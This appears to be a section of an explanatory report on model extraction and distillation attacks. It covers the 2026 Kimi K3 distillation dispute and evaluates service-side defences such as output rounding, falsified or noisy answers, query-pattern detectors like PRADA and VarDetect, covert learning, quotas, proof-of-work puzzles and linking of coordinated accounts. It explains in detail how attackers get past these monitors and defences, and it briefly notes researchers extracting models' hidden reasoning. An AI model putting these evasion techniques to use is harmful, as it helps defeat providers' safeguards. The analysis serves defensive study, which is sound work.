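Moonshot denied it. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Given those dates, Fable 5 can't have supplied the data for most of K3's training, but a developer can add a competitor's answers in a final round of training, which takes much less time. The reply also doesn't address the 3.4 million exchanges with earlier versions of Claude that Anthropic reported in February.

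Shen also quotes AI experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They objected that US officials had given no justification for the claim and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The copyright objection concerns only whether distillation is theft. Some experts pointed to technical innovations in K3 as another explanation for its performance. On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

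The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* cites a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who found that K3 gave its name as Claude in a significant share of answers. This suggests that its training data included text written by Claude. The finding can't show whether Moonshot collected that text through fraudulent accounts or from the public internet, where people often post Claude's answers, and it doesn't show how much the text improved K3.

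An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, sides with the accusers and concludes that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". The article relies largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed, so it adds little independent evidence. Both companies compete with the laboratories they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

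The number of queries is a poor guide to how much they helped. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but a few well-chosen answers can help more than many ordinary ones. The researchers who copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using generated photos measured the copy before the first query, so they could separate the target's contribution from the rest. The equivalent for Kimi K3 would be a second version trained without any of Claude's answers, which only Moonshot could produce.

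## Can a service change its answers so that they leak less?

OpenAI blocked the cheapest attacks on the last layer of its language models by changing what its API returned, without changing the models. The changes available to any service range from mild ones, such as dropping decimals that few customers read, to giving wrong answers on purpose.

### Rounding the scores

An exact confidence score gives the attacker an exact linear equation. If the service rounds its scores to two decimals, each answer gives only a range:

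| Returned score | True score | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.495 to 0.505 | −0.02 to 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.895 to 0.905 | 2.14 to 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.985 to 0.995 | 4.18 to 5.29 |
| 1.00 | above 0.995 | above 5.29 |

Rounding the scores hides the least information near the decision boundary. A small rounding error in a score p becomes an error about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large in the logit. That factor is 4 at a score of 0.50 and about 100 at 0.99, so an attacker can recover the logit most accurately from inputs close to the boundary.

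Take the running example, 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6. The attacker starts with (0, 0) and (5, 0) and gets 0.00 and 1.00, which reveal little more than labels would. The boundary must lie between these inputs, so the attacker tries (2.5, 0) and (1.25, 0) and gets 0.82 and 0.10. The corresponding logits are about 1.516 and −2.197, which gives

w₁ = (1.516 + 2.197)/1.25 = 2.97 and b = 1.516 − 2.5 × 2.97 = −5.91

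A fifth query, at (0, 2.5), returns 0.27, which gives w₂ = 1.97. The copy's boundary crosses the axes at 1.99 and 3.01, close to the target's 2 and 3. With hard labels, the attacker needed 23 queries to get slightly closer. A two-decimal score has 101 possible values, so it can provide up to 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no.

Tramèr and colleagues ran their equation-solving attack on rounded scores. With four or five decimals, it worked as well as before. With two or three, it was weaker but still did far better than extraction from labels alone. Rounding can hinder the attack on decision trees more, because that attack recognises a leaf by its score, and leaves with scores of 0.831 and 0.834 become indistinguishable when both are rounded to 0.83.

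Rounding probabilities to two decimal places doesn't affect customers who want only a decision, but it makes the service less useful to a bank that ranks card payments by fraud risk, since risks of 0.1% and 0.4% both become 0.00.

### Returning misleading probabilities

A service can also keep the most likely class correct and falsify the other probabilities. An image classifier that gives 60% to "cat", 30% to "dog" and 10% to "truck" could swap the last two. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, mention a 2020 defence by Orekondy and colleagues that alters the probabilities to spoil the copy's training. It chooses probabilities that push the copy's weights in a direction as different as possible from the one in which the true probabilities would push them.

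An attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the top label alone. A defence that keeps that label correct can therefore do no more than limit the attacker to hard labels. This makes little difference to an attacker with real photos, since Shafran and colleagues found that labels and scores gave almost equally accurate copies. An attacker who has few real images and has to send random ones loses more. The defence also harms honest customers who use the runner-up classes, for instance to decide which cases a person should check.

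### Rounding against weight recovery

The attacks that recover a ReLU network's weights from its logits look easier to stop by rounding, because they compare outputs at inputs a tiny distance apart, and those outputs can differ by as little as 10^−11. In an MIT course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against the attack that Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov presented in 2020. The attack succeeded in eight of nine runs on unrounded outputs and in none once the service rounded them to 32-bit precision (the nearest 5 × 10^−10). This rounding changed the outputs by about one part in ten billion, which no customer would notice.

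Noman and colleagues then designed an attack for rounded outputs, which takes large steps instead of tiny ones. Suppose a logit rises by 3 for each unit of x₁ and the service rounds it to the nearest 0.01. A step of 0.001 units changes the logit by 0.003, which rounding usually hides. A step of 2 units changes it by 6, and dividing the rounded change by 2 gives the slope with an error of at most 0.005.

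The two points must lie in the same flat region of the network, or the slope will mix two regions. To check, the attacker queries the midpoint and sees whether its output is halfway between the other two. The attacker moves the points further apart if their outputs differ by too few rounding steps, and closer together if the midpoint test fails. The difference between the slopes in two neighbouring regions gives the weights of the unit that switches between them, up to sign and scale.

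The new attack recovered small networks with one hidden layer until the rounding became fairly coarse:

| Precision | Outputs rounded to the nearest | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 0.0000000005 | 6 of 6 |
| 20 bits | 0.000002 | 6 of 6 |
| 18 bits | 0.000008 | 5 of 6 |
| 16 bits | 0.00003 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 bits | 0.008 | 0 of 6 |

Coarser rounding forces the attacker to use wider intervals, and eventually these no longer fit between two bends. More queries didn't help: on a wider network, the attack used 7.7 million queries at 32 bits and failed at 16 bits after 31.5 million. (The test for success was lenient, because a copy passed if its average error was less than half the average size of the target's output. The best copies at 32 bits had errors of around 0.01%.)

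Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to 16 bits is roughly the threshold for safety, and that rounding to 8 bits is safe and adds about 0.1% output error. Their own preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers contradicts this. In a single run at each setting, the attack produced copies with errors of 11% to 12% at 32, 16 and 8 bits, and failed only at 4. The largest network tested had about 3,300 parameters, so relying on any of these thresholds for a larger one would be unwise. Returning only a yes or no doesn't rule out weight recovery either, although attackers have then needed billions of queries.

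Rounding works as a defense only if the service rounds the outputs. When Noman and colleagues instead rounded the network's weights and returned exact outputs, the original attack remained almost perfect down to 16 bits, because a network with rounded weights is still an ordinary ReLU network.

### Training a network to resist extraction

Kurian and Aysu leave the outputs exact and change the network. During training, they add a penalty for differences between the hidden units in a layer:

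loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of squared differences between the units' weights)

A larger λ makes the units more alike. The attacker identifies a unit by how the slope of the output changes where that unit switches, and Kurian and Aysu reason that similar units will switch together, making each unit's effect on the slope harder to measure. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished network runs as fast as before. Protecting the first layer should be enough, because the attacker needs that layer's outputs to work on the second.

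The tests used 13 networks, seven of them trained on handwritten digits. The existing attack had taken between 14 minutes and four hours to extract the unprotected versions. It failed to extract the protected ones within 48 hours. Accuracy on digits rose or fell by less than one percentage point.

The explanation they give for this is faulty, though. Their example has two units with identical weights, and they claim that the attacker will measure a mixture and get the wrong answer. Suppose both units have weights (1, 2) and contribute to the output with factors c₁ and c₂. Where they switch, the slope changes by

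c₁ × (1, 2) + c₂ × (1, 2) = (c₁ + c₂) × (1, 2)

The ratio is still correct at 1 to 2. The attacker can replace the two units with one without losing anything, so any protection must come from units that are similar but not identical.

They also calculate the share of inputs for which exactly one of two units is active, and treat it as the attacker's chance of success. For one network with eight hidden layers, this share fell from 74% to 0.17%. But an attacker searches along lines for the exact places where the slope changes, so they don't have to land in that narrow strip by luck, and the two bends remain distinct even when they are close together.

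Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, checked how often the units switch together. They made between 116,000 and 302,000 small test steps around the bends in each of six protected digit networks. At step sizes up to about 0.00003, no step crossed the activation boundaries of two first-layer units. The attacker's measurements were therefore clean, so the attack must have failed at a later stage.

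The error occurred when the attack grouped the bends by unit. The original program assigned two bends to the same unit if enough of their relative weights agreed, and with 784 inputs, ten agreeing weights were enough. Different units with similar weights easily pass this test, and a single false match merges two groups. In the protected network with 64 units per layer, over 50,000 false matches merged all 64 first-layer units into one group.

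The remedy is to compare all the weights at once. Suppose two bends give the weights p = (1, 2, 2) and q = (2, 4, 5). A rule that requires two matching ratios would accept them as the same unit, since the first two weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 in both. Wu and colleagues instead find the multiple of q closest to p, which here is 0.444q, and subtract it from p. The remainder has 11% of the length of p, whereas for two bends of the same unit it would be almost zero. Wu and colleagues also require the biases to agree at the same scale, which separates units with parallel activation boundaries.

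With this rule, the attack recovered every first-layer unit in all six networks, up to sign, with relative errors of at most about 0.0000002. It had recovered none with the old rule. Wu and colleagues did not extract the later layers, but Kurian and Aysu had relied on the first layer to protect the rest. Wu and colleagues assume that the API returns raw numerical outputs. The attack in Kurian and Aysu's tests also needed scores, although their threat model includes attackers who see only labels.

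Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that their defence "does not improve the theoretical security". Their 48-hour test showed only that existing software, written for undefended networks, failed. Running the 2020 attack on rounded outputs had the same weakness.

### Random wrong answers

The defences described so far always or nearly always keep the label correct. A service could also flip each yes/no answer with probability r, which would make a simple line search unreliable. Suppose the secret credit-score cut-off is 613 and the service wrongly approves a score of 512. The attacker then searches below 512, gets only refusals, and concludes that the cut-off is 512. If r is 10%, all ten answers in such a search will be correct only 35% of the time.

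The attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. A majority of five is wrong only if at least three answers are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

Five repeats therefore cut the error from 10% to 0.86%. The credit-score search now takes 50 queries and succeeds 92% of the time.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that repetition defeats this defence for any yes/no classifier and any flip probability below one half. If an attack takes q queries without noise and fails with probability at most δ, then an attack with majority votes takes

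(8/(1 − 2r)²) × q × ln(q/δ)

queries and fails with probability at most 2δ. For r = 0.1, q = 100 and δ = 0.01, the first factor is 12.5 and the logarithm is 9.2, which gives about 11,500 queries. The formula is generous. Thirteen repeats of each query, or 1,300 in total, are already enough to get all 100 majority votes right with 99% probability.

The number of queries rises steeply only as r approaches one half, where the answers become useless to everyone. The first factor is 200 at r = 0.4 and 20,000 at r = 0.49. With more than two classes, the attacker may succeed even if most answers are wrong. If a service with ten classes gives the correct one 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, each wrong class appears in fewer than 7% of answers, so the correct class is still the most common answer.

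Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that when the service flipped 40% of its answers, copying the linear classifier with 64 features took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65 at Amazon's price. Without the defence, the same precision took 900 queries and cost $0.09. They used a learning algorithm designed for noisy answers, which is more efficient than majority voting but needs to know the flip probability. It divides the problem into two-dimensional searches.

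The increase is close to what the information measure predicts. At r = 0.4, someone who knew the model exactly would still be 0.97 bits uncertain about each answer, so a one-bit answer can reveal at most 0.03 bits about the model. The attacker therefore needs at least 34 times as many queries as they would with perfectly chosen queries and noiseless answers. In the experiment, the ratio was 41. The noise would cost the attacker an extra $3.56, while an ordinary customer who asked once would get the wrong answer 40% of the time.

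### Wrong answers that stay the same

Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker if the service stores its first answer and returns it every time. In 2020, Zheng, Ye and colleagues combined this with falsifying answers only near the decision boundary, in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. Attackers running line searches would then get unreliable answers, while customers with clear-cut cases would still get correct ones.

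The service first chooses the width Δ of a sensitive zone on each side of the boundary. When a query arrives, it changes one feature at a time by Δ, up and down, and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the input is in the zone. This can take two extra model evaluations per feature, although the service can stop at the first change. For an input in the zone, the service returns the true label with probability

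1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε)

and the opposite label otherwise. It stores the result for next time. A smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 0.64 the answer is correct 78% of the time, and at ε = 0.01 only 53.5% of the time.

The guarantee, called boundary differential privacy, applies to pairs of inputs in the zone. If an attacker thinks two such inputs are equally likely to have the same true label or different ones, seeing both answers can change those odds only by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε. With ε = 0.01, the odds change by at most about 1%, so the attacker learns almost nothing from the two answers about whether the boundary runs between the inputs.

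Zheng and colleagues tested this with ε = 0.01 and Δ = 1/8 on features scaled from −1 to 1. The targets were logistic regressions and small neural networks for four tasks, such as recognising poisonous mushrooms. The attacker used Tramèr and colleagues' line searches and up to 20,000 queries. The defence lowered the copies' fidelity on uniformly drawn inputs by up to 12 percentage points, but by only five or six for the neural networks with more than two classes. Fidelity also levelled off, usually before 5,000 queries.

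The defence affected honest users to a similar degree. For most of the targets, about 10% to 20% of the answers on ordinary test data were false, and for a logistic regression that predicted income, more than 20% were. Zheng and colleagues argue that the defence is still worthwhile for the service, because the last few points of fidelity take the most queries to gain. In one case, an attacker had used 15,000 queries to raise fidelity from 90% to 97%, and the defence cancelled this gain while making 11% of the answers to honest users false.

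The errors also fall on particular people. A lender using this defence would decide borderline applications almost at random, and an applicant who got a wrong answer would get it again by reapplying.

Zheng and colleagues claim that an attacker can't locate the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries are issued". Their guarantee doesn't support this, because it covers only two answers at a time. The service stores each answer only for that exact input, so an attacker can change a feature by a thousandth and get a newly randomized answer. Inputs on the yes side of the zone get a yes 53.5% of the time, and those on the no side 46.5%. About a thousand queries on each side would usually reveal the difference.

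An attacker can locate the boundary with fewer queries by finding the edges of the zone. In the running example with Δ = 1/8, the answers along the x₁ axis are always no up to 1.875, always yes from 2.125, and erratic in between. An attacker who finds both edges can place the boundary halfway between them, at 2, as with two robust counterfactuals. The levelling-off in the experiments may therefore be a limit of line searches that treat every answer as correct.

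In a second version of the defence, the noise fades gradually with distance from the boundary, so it has no edges. This version lowered fidelity by up to four points more than the first for logistic regression, while still answering more than 80% of queries correctly. But it also falsifies some answers far from the boundary. And because it is always more likely to return the true label than a false one, averaging over neighbouring inputs should work here as well.

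### Privacy for the training data is a different promise

Differential privacy was originally a way to protect individuals in a dataset, and many services could use it when training a model. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of producing any particular model. Someone who observes the model then learns little about whether that person's record was included.

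Training a classifier this way doesn't make it harder to copy. If a lender did so and then published all three parameters, its promise to past applicants would still hold, so the promise doesn't keep the parameters secret. It does limit the harm to people in the training data if someone extracts the model, because membership inference will work less well on the copy.

### Using a different model for every query

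Alabdulmohsin and others proposed in 2014 that a service should learn a distribution of accurate linear classifiers and draw a new one for each query. The classifiers agree on clear-cut inputs and disagree near the boundary, so the noise again depends on the input. Repeating a query reveals only which answer is more common among the classifiers, and near the boundary the two answers are about equally common.

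Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that this defense stopped the adaptive attacks they tried. Such attacks soon send nearly all their queries close to the boundary, where the service's answers were wrong about half the time. The attacker could not tell for which inputs the majority answer would be misleading.

They then broke the defence with a much simpler, non-adaptive method. For a boundary through the origin, the attacker draws random inputs of length 1, reverses the sign of every input that gets a no, and adds them all up. All the inputs in the sum then lean towards the yes side, and their components along the boundary cancel out, so the sum points at a right angle to the boundary. The noise mostly affects inputs that lie along the boundary, which contribute little to the sum in that direction.

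This took up to about 10,000 queries ($1 at Amazon's price) to bring the distance between the weight vectors down to 0.1, and about ten million ($1,000) to bring it down to 0.001. Without the defence, nine cents' worth of queries had been enough to reach a distance of 0.0001. The defence therefore took away the advantage of adaptive queries, and the number of queries now grows roughly with the square of the precision instead of its logarithm. But the attacker can send all the queries at once, since none of them depends on an earlier answer.

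Random inputs of this kind look nothing like a real customer's, and a service could decide to answer them falsely, as Shafran and colleagues' hybrid target does. The attacker can then send realistic inputs instead. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite a standard result from learning theory for someone who only collects random examples with their answers. If the model behind the API has an error rate of v, the attacker can train a copy whose error rate is at most v + a with on the order of

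(v + a) × D/a²

examples, where D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. For a linear classifier with 64 features and a boundary through the origin, D is 64. If v is 5% and a is 1%, the formula gives 38,400 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or about $4 at Amazon's price. A service that degraded its model until it was wrong 15% of the time would raise this to 102,400 examples, or about $10. Its customers would get three times as many wrong answers, and the attacker would pay $6 more.

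Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest from their experiments that a service may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction, but they leave a thorough investigation to future work. The case is strongest for attackers who want a copy that does well on ordinary inputs, because they need the same answers that customers pay for. An attacker who wants exact weights needs much more precision than most customers do, so the service can reduce precision with less harm to customers.

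## Can a service recognise an attack from the queries it receives?

A service that doesn't want to falsify its answers can still refuse to serve attackers, if it can tell them from customers. Many extraction attacks use queries that few customers would send. In a line search, for example, the attacker may change only one feature, and each step is half as long as the one before. Attackers who recover a ReLU network's weights from hard labels send hundreds of thousands of queries close to a single bend. Attackers who have no real photos send noise or the output of a generator.

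These query patterns do not prove bad intent. A mortgage broker who wants to know how much a client can borrow may also find the limit by repeatedly halving the range, and a customer testing whether a classifier handles small changes will send many nearly identical images.

### Testing the distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector that examines how a customer's queries relate to each other and ignores what each one looks like. For every new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same customer that the target put in the same class. To save memory, it compares new queries only with a spread-out selection of the old ones. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to do the same.

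An attacker's distances often look different. In the attack by Papernot and colleagues that starts from 100 real digits, each new image changes all 784 pixels of an earlier one by 0.1. Its distance from that image is therefore

0.1 × √784 = 2.8

or slightly less if some pixels can't get any lighter or darker. Thousands of queries end up at nearly the same distance, which puts a spike in the curve.

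Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it runs the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve. The result, W, lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 if the distances fit the curve well. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold that the service chooses. Juuti and colleagues tried this on classifiers for handwritten digits and German traffic signs, and counted how many queries each attack sent before the alarm:

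| | Digits, threshold 0.96 | Signs, threshold 0.87 | Signs, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line searches | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Steps that raise the copy's loss (Papernot) | 120 | 430 | 430 |
| Steps towards a random other class | 130 | Missed | 440 |
| Random colour shifts | Not tested | 550 | 440 |
| False alarms | 0% | 0% | 0.1%, with one type of customer left out |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched to artificial queries. The attacks that alter images began with 100 real digits or 430 real signs, and the line searches began after 5,000 random queries.

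At the lower threshold for traffic signs, PRADA missed one attack because the distances between its queries happened to resemble those between ordinary photos. The higher threshold caught the attack but also raised many false alarms about simulated cars that photographed the same sign 30 times as they approached it. The 0.1% false-alarm rate doesn't include these cars. Juuti and colleagues concede that PRADA may not be reliable in every deployment.

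A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per block of 50 queries can still produce many false alarms. If 10,000 honest customers send 6,000 queries each, they produce 1.2 million blocks and about 1,200 false alarms. Lowering the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attackers through. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper bounds on how often detectors that store past queries can catch an attack at a given false-alarm rate. The paper is about adversarial inputs, but the same trade-off applies to detecting extraction.

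PRADA also starts too late to protect the simplest models. It does not check for an attack until it has 100 distances, but Tramèr and colleagues needed only 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression from its confidence scores.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Juuti and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about PRADA can get past it by sending 300% to 1,000% more queries. For the Papernot attack on a digit classifier, the number of queries rose from 1,600 to about 15,900. At Google's 2016 price, the attacker would pay $8 instead of 80 cents.

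Some attacks evade detection even though they weren't designed to. *D-ADD* (2025) finds that PRADA is insensitive to data-free attacks and to Knockoff Nets, which sends the target unrelated real photos. Sending only real photos doesn't create the artificial spacing that PRADA is designed to detect.

In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), Pal, Gupta and colleagues describe VarDetect, a later detector that also keeps a history of each user's queries. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a few numbers, and compares the distribution of a user's compressed queries with that of ordinary ones. They report that VarDetect raised an alarm for all three types of attack queries they tested and also caught attackers who knew about it. When VarDetect acted on its alarms automatically, the attackers' copies performed poorly.

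This result is better than PRADA's, but VarDetect still relies on a difference between the attacker's inputs and everyone else's. Such a detector would find very little difference in the attack described by Shafran and colleagues, which produces a good copy of an image classifier by sending it a few thousand real training photos.

### Queries that no practical monitor can tell from random ones

For some models, a better detector wouldn't help. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, ask whether a learner can use queries to find a good copy of the target while an onlooker who sees every query and answer learns no more than random examples would reveal.

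Suppose a model has 10,000 yes/no features, about 100 of them secret. It answers yes if an odd number of the secret features are set to 1, but gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. An attacker can check whether feature 7 is secret by setting it to 1 and all the others to 0, and repeating the query a few times in case of a wrong answer. Doing this for every feature reveals all the secret ones, but a monitor would notice immediately, because each query contains a single 1 and a random input has about 5,000.

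With random inputs, by contrast, slightly more than 10,000 answers would give the attacker enough equations to solve for the secret if every answer were correct. But the chance that 10,000 answers are all correct is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 in 10^44, and a few wrong equations ruin the solution. Cryptographers call this problem learning parity with noise (LPN). They know of no efficient way to solve it for large numbers of features, and have based public-key encryption on the assumption that none exists.

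Canetti and Karchmer combine the advantages of both approaches. Their learner hides each revealing query under a mask that looks random to everyone else, and accounts for the mask when interpreting the answers. If LPN is hard at the low noise level in this example, no efficient onlooker can distinguish the masked queries from random inputs.

They extend this to decision trees with yes/no features, as long as the tree's size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. Here they need a stronger assumption, that LPN stays hard even for algorithms whose running time is only somewhat short of exponential. The learner's copy is then almost as good as the best decision tree of that size. For any efficient monitor,

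P(alarm about the covert learner) ≈ P(alarm about a customer who sends random inputs)

The monitor is about as likely to accuse a customer who sends masked queries as one who sends random queries, because otherwise it could distinguish the two kinds of query, which the assumption rules out. A monitor that wrongly accuses 1% of customers who send random queries will therefore catch the covert learner only about 1% of the time.

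Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2022) shows that, under the same LPN assumption, no efficient defence that only analyses queries can be both complete and sound for all models that such decision trees can compute. A complete defence lets honest customers use the model freely, and a sound one catches attackers and stops them from copying the model.

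These theorems assume that ordinary traffic consists of uniformly random yes/no values, but real traffic doesn't. Few loan applicants are both teenage and retired, and a photo looks nothing like random pixels. A lender could flag impossible combinations of answers, and neither theorem shows how to make masked queries resemble real applications. The theorems also don't show that an attacker can copy a neural network trained on photos in this way. PRADA's success against particular attacks is consistent with the theorems, because those attackers didn't try to make their queries look random.

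Karchmer also shows that detection can have provable benefits. If a model is hard to learn from ordinary examples, and the defence restricts every customer to queries that resemble ordinary ones, then customers can't copy the model. But ordinary examples are enough to learn many useful models, including linear classifiers and image classifiers. Attackers who copy models this way don't need covert learning, since their queries already look ordinary.

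Covert learning also hides only the content of the queries. The service can still count them and see which account sent each one and who paid for it.

### Quotas and prices

Suppose a service limits each account to 1,000 queries a day. The query counts from earlier attacks would then take this long:

| Attack | Queries | With one account | With 24,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, hard labels | 2,050 | 3 days | Under a day |
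| Softmax model, hard labels | 26,000 | 26 days | Under a day |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, no real images | 20 million | About 55 years | Under a day |
| Weights of a four-layer digit network | 5.3 billion | About 14,500 years | About 7 months |

The quota stops the large attacks only if the attacker can't open more accounts, and it hardly delays the small ones. It would also shut out a bank that needs to check 50,000 card payments a day.

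Higher prices don't separate attackers from customers any better, because someone copying a simple model may well send fewer queries than many customers do. To make the 2,050 queries cost $1,000, the service would have to charge about 49 cents per query, and the bank would then pay more than $24,000 a day.

### Puzzles that get harder with suspicion

A service could make suspicious customers spend more computing time instead of raising the price for everyone. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make users solve a puzzle before they see the model's answer. The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random. The service sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for an ending that makes the hash of the whole string begin with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on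 average, so 10 zeros take about a thousand attempts and 20 take about a million. The service can check the solution with a single hash.

To set the difficulty of the puzzles, the service trains a group of models, called teachers, on its own data and compares their answers to each query. A query adds little to the user's running total if nearly all the teachers give the same answer, and more if their answers differ, as they tend to on unfamiliar inputs. The puzzles get harder as the total moves away from what an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries.

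The effect on attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier depended on what the attacker sent:

| Inputs | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real in-distribution photos (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Photos from CIFAR-100 (Knockoff Nets) | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Generated images (data-free) | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

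An ordinary user with 9,000 queries waited 182 seconds instead of 148. Dziedzic and colleagues write that most attackers needed more than a hundred times as long, but only 8 of the 20 attack runs they list took that long, and all 8 used borrowed photos. The attacker with the most accurate copy used MixMatch and waited only half a minute longer. The added delay was short because MixMatch needs few queries, as it also trains on photos the target hasn't labelled, and because the teachers mostly agree about real photos.

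The delays also cost an attacker little. If a processor core rents for 5 cents an hour, 24 hours of puzzles cost $1.20, and the extra 30 days for the data-free attack cost about $36. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware solves the puzzles sooner. The puzzles could also annoy some honest customers. A hospital's unusual scans will often split the teachers' vote and so bring harder puzzles, even though those are the scans for which the hospital most needs help.

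A running total is also less effective when an attacker spreads queries over many accounts. Dziedzic and colleagues suggested that the service could then set each puzzle's difficulty from the current query alone, but left testing this to future work.

### Recognising many accounts as one attacker

The 2026 campaigns against language models spread their queries across so many accounts that a per-account quota would have done little to stop them. The roughly 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported in February averaged 667 exchanges each over the whole period. In the July campaign against OpenAI, users averaged about four suspicious requests each over the two busiest days. The customer requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude averaged fewer than six per account per day.

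Providers therefore look for signs that accounts belong together. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It also says hundreds of accounts sent variations of a prompt asking Claude to act as a data analyst tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. One such prompt may look harmless on its own. The company has built classifiers to find these patterns and tools to detect coordinated accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It has also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says attackers exploited most often to set up fraudulent accounts.

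OpenAI responded similarly. According to The Tribune, the company banned or restricted fraudulent accounts, strengthened its sign-up controls and widened its monitoring of related networks. OpenAI also shared its findings with government channels and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to Tom's Hardware.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for subscriptions that are used far more than expected. The agencies say that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, because a campaign spread over several of them may look small to each. They advise providers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, which would harm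 an honest customer who was flagged by mistake.

Neither the companies nor the agencies have published figures on how well these measures work. A provider can count the accounts it bans but not those it misses. Anthropic says that a new account replaces each one it bans, and Just Security says this happens within hours. Anthropic also describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

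Some outside evidence suggests that providers can close particular loopholes. In early July, independent researchers got models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal their hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged their report. This shows that the providers fixed a technical weakness, but not that they can recognise someone who collects ordinary answers.

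Research on that problem has moved from single accounts to groups. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (2026) describes a detector that converts each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compares a batch of recent prompts with past harmless ones. Because it compares batches, the detector doesn't have to decide whether any single prompt is malicious. A batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service.

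*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) comes closest to an independent measurement. It assumes that the provider has failed to link the accounts through their payments, devices or internet addresses, and can use only the queries. The monitor checks whether accounts change topic together, after allowing for how specialised each account is. On real chat traffic with simulated campaigns added, it detected campaigns padded with other queries in 50% to 96% of the weeks reserved for testing. At a 50% detection rate, a campaign would have a 6% chance of going unnoticed for four weeks if the weeks were independent, and an attacker with thousands of accounts may need less than four weeks.

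The paper calls such monitoring "a filter, not a wall". It also warns that the monitor detects coordinated changes of topic, whatever their cause. A customer who benchmarks a model from ten accounts looks the same as a distiller, and if the provider followed the agencies' advice and altered its responses, the benchmark results would be wrong.
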